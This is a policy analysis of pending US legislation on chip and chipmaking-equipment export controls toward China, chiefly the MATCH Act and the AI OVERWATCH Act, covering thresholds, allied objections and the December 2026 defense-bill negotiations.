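The White House had not named the "key allies" it wanted to follow American controls, though Crowell & Moring took them to be Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. The MATCH Act would make it a legal duty to carry out the plan's threat against allies that supply what American companies are barred from selling, and it would also cover subsystems. Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, introduced it in the House in April 2026, and Senator Pete Ricketts leads it in the Senate. By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill.

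The original text of the House's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) directs officials to draw up two lists. One contains machines and components that China can't produce in high volume at comparable quality. Nobody could export these to China, except to factories that foreign companies already own and operate there. The other contains Chinese factories that could receive no items under American jurisdiction. It includes advanced chip factories and the facilities of five chipmakers (SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT and YMTC) and every Chinese toolmaker.

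Including toolmakers in the bill would restrict subsystems more than any list of parts. The bill covers foreign products that contain any controlled American content or a chip presumably made with American technology. Nearly every modern pump or generator has such a chip in its controls, so a Japanese supplier could lose the right to sell even an ordinary pump to a Chinese toolmaker.

In June Baumgartner offered a revised version as an amendment to the House defense bill.

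| | Bill of April 2026 | Amendment of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to match US controls | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | 90 days | 60 days |
| Servicing of restricted equipment | License required, with a policy of denial | License required |
| Types of component officials must consider | Left to officials | Electrostatic chucks, DUV light sources, and certain radio-frequency generators, matching networks, optics and lasers |

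Under the amendment, officials who left one of the named components off the list would have to explain why to Congress and certify that the government had no information suggesting it belonged there. This would make it hard for BIS to ignore subsystems again. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* reports that lawmakers also dropped a blanket ban on cryogenic etching machines, which cut deep holes at very low temperatures.

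*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the version of the bill leaders agreed on in December gives allies 150 days. That version would restrict the sale and servicing of equipment from ASML and Tokyo Electron. ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, permission that would almost certainly have been refused under the original bill.

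That concession may matter more than the deadline. TrendForce cites sources who expect China's immersion DUV machines to deteriorate sharply within a year without ASML's routine maintenance, and McGuire doubts that China could keep them running at all. A servicing ban would reduce the output of machines China already owns, which a ban on new sales can't do. The effect of a license requirement depends on BIS, where the same officials who approved almost 880,000 AI chips for China could also approve maintenance visits. The bill defines servicing broadly enough to include software updates, remote diagnosis and training, so BIS would at least have a say over most of what ASML's engineers do.

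If allies didn't comply in time, the United States would extend its own controls to their exports, using American subsystems as leverage. The bill suggests restricting what foreign companies may do with "essential components" already under American jurisdiction. For example, Washington could bar ASML from putting a light source from San Diego into a machine for China.

### The objections of toolmakers and allies

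ASML calls the bill a bad idea that would speed up the development of Chinese equipment, according to the Chinese technology site Kuai Keji (2026). CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* similarly argues that controls have led Chinese chipmakers to "design out" American machines in favor of Chinese and third-country ones, which costs American toolmakers revenue they would have spent on research.

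IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that the bill puts up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk. JPMorgan expects the bill to reduce ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 percent, according to Yeh (2026), writing for the Taiwanese outlet SunMedia. That reduction is about half of China's current share of the company's revenue, so the bank apparently doesn't expect ASML to lose all its sales there.

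Supporters of the controls can reply that China was trying to replace foreign equipment long before October 2022; its government set up a national chip fund in 2014. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, from CSIS, which also published the warning about designing out, says people often debate this without real-world data. Chinese purchases from the five toolmakers rose by two-thirds in the two years after the first broad controls, which doesn't fit a simple story of lost business. Some of that increase was probably stockpiling in case of stricter rules, which would mean lower sales later. ASML expects about 20 percent of its revenue to come from China in 2026, down from the figure of about 33 percent for 2025 given in LatestLY's *US Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan MATCH Act to Tighten Semiconductor Equipment Exports*.

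The disagreement is over how quickly Chinese suppliers could replace the parts a ban would cut off. A ban gives those suppliers guaranteed customers, but it also forces Chinese toolmakers to use worse parts until the suppliers catch up. ASML's chief executive has said China is 10 to 15 years from matching the company's most advanced machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that China had built a prototype of such a machine, but CNAS notes that it reportedly won't be commercially usable before 2030. If the gap is that long, the controls could delay China by several years at a time when AI chips matter a great deal. Chinese suppliers may catch up much sooner on simpler subsystems, such as gas delivery units, so the toolmakers' objection is stronger there.

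The Dutch government objects to the bill mainly because it regards it as unacceptable "long-arm" jurisdiction. It wants each country to decide on its own exports, and members of the Dutch parliament have backed the government. EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026) describes resistance to limits on DUV machines and on support for machines already in China. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, also insists that allies should agree on controls through consultation.

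Japan has similar interests, because the bill would affect Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon. It also has more reason to fear retaliation. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that senior Chinese officials had warned Japan of severe economic consequences if it further restricted the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment.

Supporters of the bill answer that consultation has already had years to work. The Netherlands and Japan imposed substantial controls after Washington asked, but their companies kept engineers in Chinese factories that American companies had to leave. Senator Ricketts's office (2026) presents the bill as a way to apply the same rules to everyone. This is a fair answer for American toolmakers, who lost orders to foreign competitors, but it is less persuasive to the Dutch government, which would be giving up revenue under a deadline set in Washington.

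The White House has kept its distance from the bill. According to a senior European official cited by Yeh, it told the EU only that the bill was Congress's initiative. Yet in July 2025 the White House itself proposed the bill's central threat, which is to use the foreign direct product rule on allies that don't cooperate.

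## Bills in Congress to fix the controls in law

The Export Control Reform Act lets the executive branch decide which AI chips need a license and which buyers get one. BIS can loosen a control without a vote in Congress, as it did for the H200 in January 2026, and it could undo the November rule on overseas data centers the same way. If Congress wrote the limits into a statute, only another law could remove them. By December 6, 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach three chip bills to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense bill, but Congress had not passed the defense bill.

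### The GAIN AI Act

An earlier attempt, the GAIN AI Act, failed in 2025. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, offered it as an amendment to that year's defense bill. Its text, printed in the Congressional Record (2025), called for a policy of denying export licenses for chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. Its main requirement was that chipmakers serve customers in the United States first, so less advanced chips could not go to countries of concern while American buyers were waiting for the same product. The Senate passed the defense bill with the amendment, 77 to 20, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025).

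House and Senate negotiators dropped the amendment from the final bill. Nvidia had lobbied against it with White House support, Faisal reports, and Banks later said the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists. Trump announced the H200 sales at about the same time, in December 2025. The amendment might not have prevented them, because a statement of policy is weaker than a prohibition. But putting American customers first would have made large sales difficult while chips were scarce.

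Banks says the January rule on H200 sales adopted the amendment's core principles. It did adopt one of them, by requiring exporters to certify that Chinese orders won't delay American ones. But BIS wrote that requirement and can remove it at any time.

### The chips covered by the AI OVERWATCH Act

Brian Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in the House ten days after Trump's H200 announcement. Banks, Warren and four other senators introduced their own version, S.4456, on April 30, 2026.

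The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) divides data-center chips into two groups. "Covered" chips would need a license if the buyer is located in China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea or Russia, or if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there. The State Department could add other arms-embargoed countries to the list. "Restricted" chips are the strongest of the covered chips, and BIS would have to refuse every application to send them to those buyers.

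A chip is restricted if its TPP is at least 21,000, the limit BIS chose in January, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 21. The H200 has a density of about 19 and is not restricted under either test. For chips first marketed after January 1, 2026, the main TPP limit falls to 4,800, with lower limits for dense chips.

| Chip | TPP | Sale to China under the April 2026 bill |
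|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | Possible with a license, after notice to Congress |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | Possible with a license, after notice to Congress |
| A new chip first marketed in 2027 | 5,000 | Barred |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | Barred |

The bill covers any data-center chip with a memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes per second or more, which includes the H20 at 4,000. It would put into law the requirement that officials imposed on Nvidia by private notice in April 2025, and Nvidia couldn't avoid it by designing another slow chip with fast memory.

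The lower limit for new products also blocks the weakened Blackwell for China that Trump suggested as a compromise in August 2025. A chip with half the B200's performance would have a TPP of 18,000, below 21,000, but would still be barred because it is a new product.

The April bill sets no end date for the ban, but BIS could start changing the thresholds two years after Commerce sends Congress a national AI strategy, and only if a majority of an interagency committee agrees. By July the sponsors had agreed to shorten the ban from two years to 18 months, according to a news item that Banks reposted in the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026).

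If Trump signed the bill at the end of December 2026 and the 18 months began then, the ban would expire in mid-2028, while he was still president. It would therefore delay his decision about Blackwell more than take it away from him. The delay would still matter, because Blackwell would be more than three years old by then.

### The 30-day review

For covered chips that aren't restricted, the bill requires BIS to notify the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees at least 30 days before approving an export. BIS must send them the application and the proposed license, including the number of chips and the buyer's name. The wait is 60 days for submissions between July 10 and September 7, when Congress is usually in recess for weeks.

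BIS must also certify several things about the sale, including that the government has "no information indicating" that the buyer has supported, or will support, China's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities, even indirectly. The bill doesn't ban Alibaba, Tencent or the other approved buyers on the Pentagon's list by name, but officials probably couldn't honestly certify sales to them.

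Another certification is that the sale won't reduce the supply of chips to American buyers. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) went further and required enough parts, including high-bandwidth memory, to meet "the entirety of the demand" in the United States. Nobody could have certified that during the shortages of 2026. Under either version, the government certifies the supply, whereas the January rule has the exporter certify it and leaves BIS to check.

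Mast's original bill modeled its congressional review of chip exports on the process for arms sales. The president has to notify Congress of large arms sales, usually 30 days ahead for countries that aren't close allies, and Congress can stop a sale by enacting a joint resolution. The bill used the same fast Senate procedure, which lets supporters force a vote if a committee doesn't act on the resolution and limits debate so that a simple majority can pass it.

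But the president can veto a joint resolution, and overriding him takes a two-thirds majority in both chambers. Trump vetoed three resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in 2019, and the Senate failed to override any of them. Congress has never blocked an arms sale by joint resolution, though presidents have sometimes changed or delayed sales to avoid a fight. The review of chip exports would also work mostly through publicity and embarrassment.

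The chip review is stricter than the arms-sale procedure in one respect. The president can skip the waiting period for an arms sale by declaring an emergency, but neither Mast's bill nor the April Senate bill contains such an exception.

The versions differ considerably on Congress's power to block a license:

| | House bill, December 2025 | Senate bill, April 2026 | House amendment, June 2026 | Version agreed for the defense bill |
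|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent or fixed-term ban on the strongest chips | No | Yes | Yes | At least 18 months |
| Congress can block other licenses | Yes, with a fast Senate procedure | No, notice only | Yes, without the fast procedure | Yes, within 30 days |
| Existing licenses | Terminated | Terminated | Terminated | Not public |

Because Mast's June amendment lacks the procedure, the majority leader could decline to schedule a vote, or opponents could use the Senate's ordinary rules to run out the 30 days. The amendment also lets a resolution name the buyer and the number of chips but no other license details, as a compromise between public debate and the confidentiality of applications.

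Congress might also struggle with the volume of technical assessments. If BIS approved most of the 100 extra applications a year that it expected under the January rule, a few committee staff would be reading about two new sets a week.

### H200 licenses and rented chips

The April Senate bill would terminate every existing license to send covered chips to Chinese companies on the day it became law. That would cancel the approvals for almost 880,000 chips, except for any that had already arrived. BIS would then have to reject new applications within one business day until two weeks after Commerce submitted the AI strategy. The bill sets no deadline for the strategy, so Commerce could prolong the freeze by leaving the strategy unfinished.

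After the freeze, BIS could license H200s again, subject to the 30-day review. The bill's effect on the chips in Hong Kong is unclear, because it treats Hong Kong as part of China but also requires licenses for transfers within a country. If the chips' owners still needed US permission to move them to the mainland, the owners would no longer have it.

It is unclear whether the final version keeps the termination clause. The Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) does not list the clause among the bill's key provisions and describes the act as writing the H200 rule into law. A law could preserve the rule and still cancel every license under it, though that would be strange. Because Nvidia's shipments are already halted, the immediate loss would be small either way.

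The April bill does little about rented chips. Its license requirement applies to the company that receives a chip, and a Malaysian data center with Chinese customers isn't a Chinese company. The July version required Commerce to certify that an export wouldn't give unauthorized users remote access. According to Faisal, the December version goes further, with language backed by Senator Dave McCormick that targets Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centers. If that language resembles the November rule, a later administration couldn't drop the control without Congress's approval. The control's effect would depend heavily on details such as the threshold of 12,000,000 TPP and the exemption for recommendation systems.

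### The defense bill on December 6, 2026

The three bills would close different gaps. The AI OVERWATCH Act deals with licensed sales, the Chip Security Act with verifying where chips are, and the MATCH Act with chipmaking equipment. Warren supports all three, and said of the Chip Security Act that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged".

The annual defense bill is a useful place for the chip bills because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. MeriTalk reported that the House Armed Services Committee approved its version 44 to 12 in June, and that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved its own 18 to 9. In July, senior senators put the chip bills into a package of agreed changes to the Senate version. Democrats were blocking debate on the defense bill the same week because of the Iran war and the cost of the package, not chips.

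Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. He gave it on December 3, the first time he had signaled support for the measures, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Congressional leaders expected to release the compromise text within days. They had not released it by December 6, and neither chamber had voted on it.

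Leaders in both chambers have now agreed to the chip bills, which is further than the GAIN AI Act got. The leaders could still remove or weaken the bills before the text is released. If both chambers pass the package with the bills in it, Trump could veto it, but he would also be vetoing military pay and weapons programs. He vetoed a defense bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him.

Shortly after giving his approval, Scott opened a hearing where senators questioned Jensen Huang for more than three hours. Banks noted that Nvidia had campaigned against the GAIN AI Act and asked Huang, "now you're saying you're for it?" Huang said he didn't recall the comment.

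The committee also wanted to hear from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had agreed to testify on December 10 but backed out. John Kennedy, a Republican on the committee, said there was "an appearance" that Commerce wasn't enforcing the chip controls. Hanson (2026), in *GOP senator threatens to subpoena Trump Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick*, notes that Kennedy presented no specific evidence that the department had knowingly let chips through. Lutnick then offered a closed-door interview, and on December 2 he committed to a public hearing on December 17.

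The senators wanted more than a promise that Lutnick would appear. Thom Tillis, another Republican, proposed authorizing a subpoena in case Lutnick failed to do so, and the committee agreed by voice vote at the end of Huang's hearing. Scott can now issue it without another vote, according to *Senate Votes to Subpoena Lutnick if He Skips Dec. 17 Hearing* (Faisal 2026). Trump called the vote "somewhat insulting" but added, "Let them issue the subpoena," according to *Lutnick Must Answer for Nvidia* (Shalev 2026).

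The dispute over Lutnick matters for the design of the AI OVERWATCH Act because his department would sign most of the certifications the act requires. Senators who doubt that Commerce enforces the current rules have reason to doubt its assurances about a Chinese buyer. The April bill partly addresses this by letting the director of national intelligence submit a separate assessment, but only of how an export would affect American leadership in AI.

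### Objections and replies

One objection to the AI OVERWATCH Act is that it would weaken the president's position in negotiations with China. He couldn't offer Beijing Blackwell sales in exchange for rare earths, for example, and a vote in Congress could upset a deal he had already made. China might also retaliate. When the three bills entered the Senate defense bill in July, Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

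Banks replies that his bill would "reinforce President Trump's policy", since the administration already refuses to sell China the most advanced chips. The bill would constrain the president only if he wanted the option of trading that policy away, and many supporters hope to prevent such a trade. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) describes a news conference Democrats held to press Trump on export controls during his meeting with Xi in September. A legal ban can also help negotiators, who can truthfully tell Beijing that they have no power to lift it.

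Chipmakers worry about lost sales. Nvidia and AMD lobbied the administration in September to remove or soften the provisions, according to Mills (2026) in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*. The ban on Blackwell-class chips would cost them little at first, because BIS doesn't license those chips for China now. Their better argument is that, in the long run, Chinese customers who can't plan on American chips will commit to Huawei's. The April bill would at least make officials test this argument, by requiring them to judge in the AI strategy whether access to American chips would lead China to reduce its own chipmaking efforts.

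FDD Action (2026), a group that backs the bill, emphasizes that it would speed up exports to allies for trusted American companies. Under the April text, these companies could export chips without a license to any country outside the embargoed group, as long as they kept ownership of the chips. They would have to keep at least half their computing power in the United States and limit ownership by investors from countries of concern to 10 percent. BIS already exempts American companies from licensing in Malaysia and the other four high-risk countries, so they would benefit more in places such as the Gulf states, where they still need licenses.

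The objection to rigid thresholds is stronger. A new chip with a TPP of 5,000 would be barred from China while an H200 with three times that performance remained eligible, which is hard to justify on security grounds. A limit of 21,000 will also fall further behind new chips each year, and the April bill would stop BIS from raising it for at least two years. But flexible thresholds allowed the H20 and the H200 into China. The date test is crude because it is meant to stop companies from designing new chips just under the limit, as Nvidia did twice. The law would set a minimum level of restriction, and BIS could still impose stricter controls under its existing powers.

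The sponsors also claim public support. Banks told a defense forum in early December that more than 60 percent of Americans opposed sending the highest-end chips to China. IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) reports that the survey behind the claim found that 57 percent wanted strict limits on such sales and 36 percent were against them. The higher figure, 64 percent, was the share who thought chip trade policy should put preventing a Chinese military advantage ahead of American companies' sales abroad.
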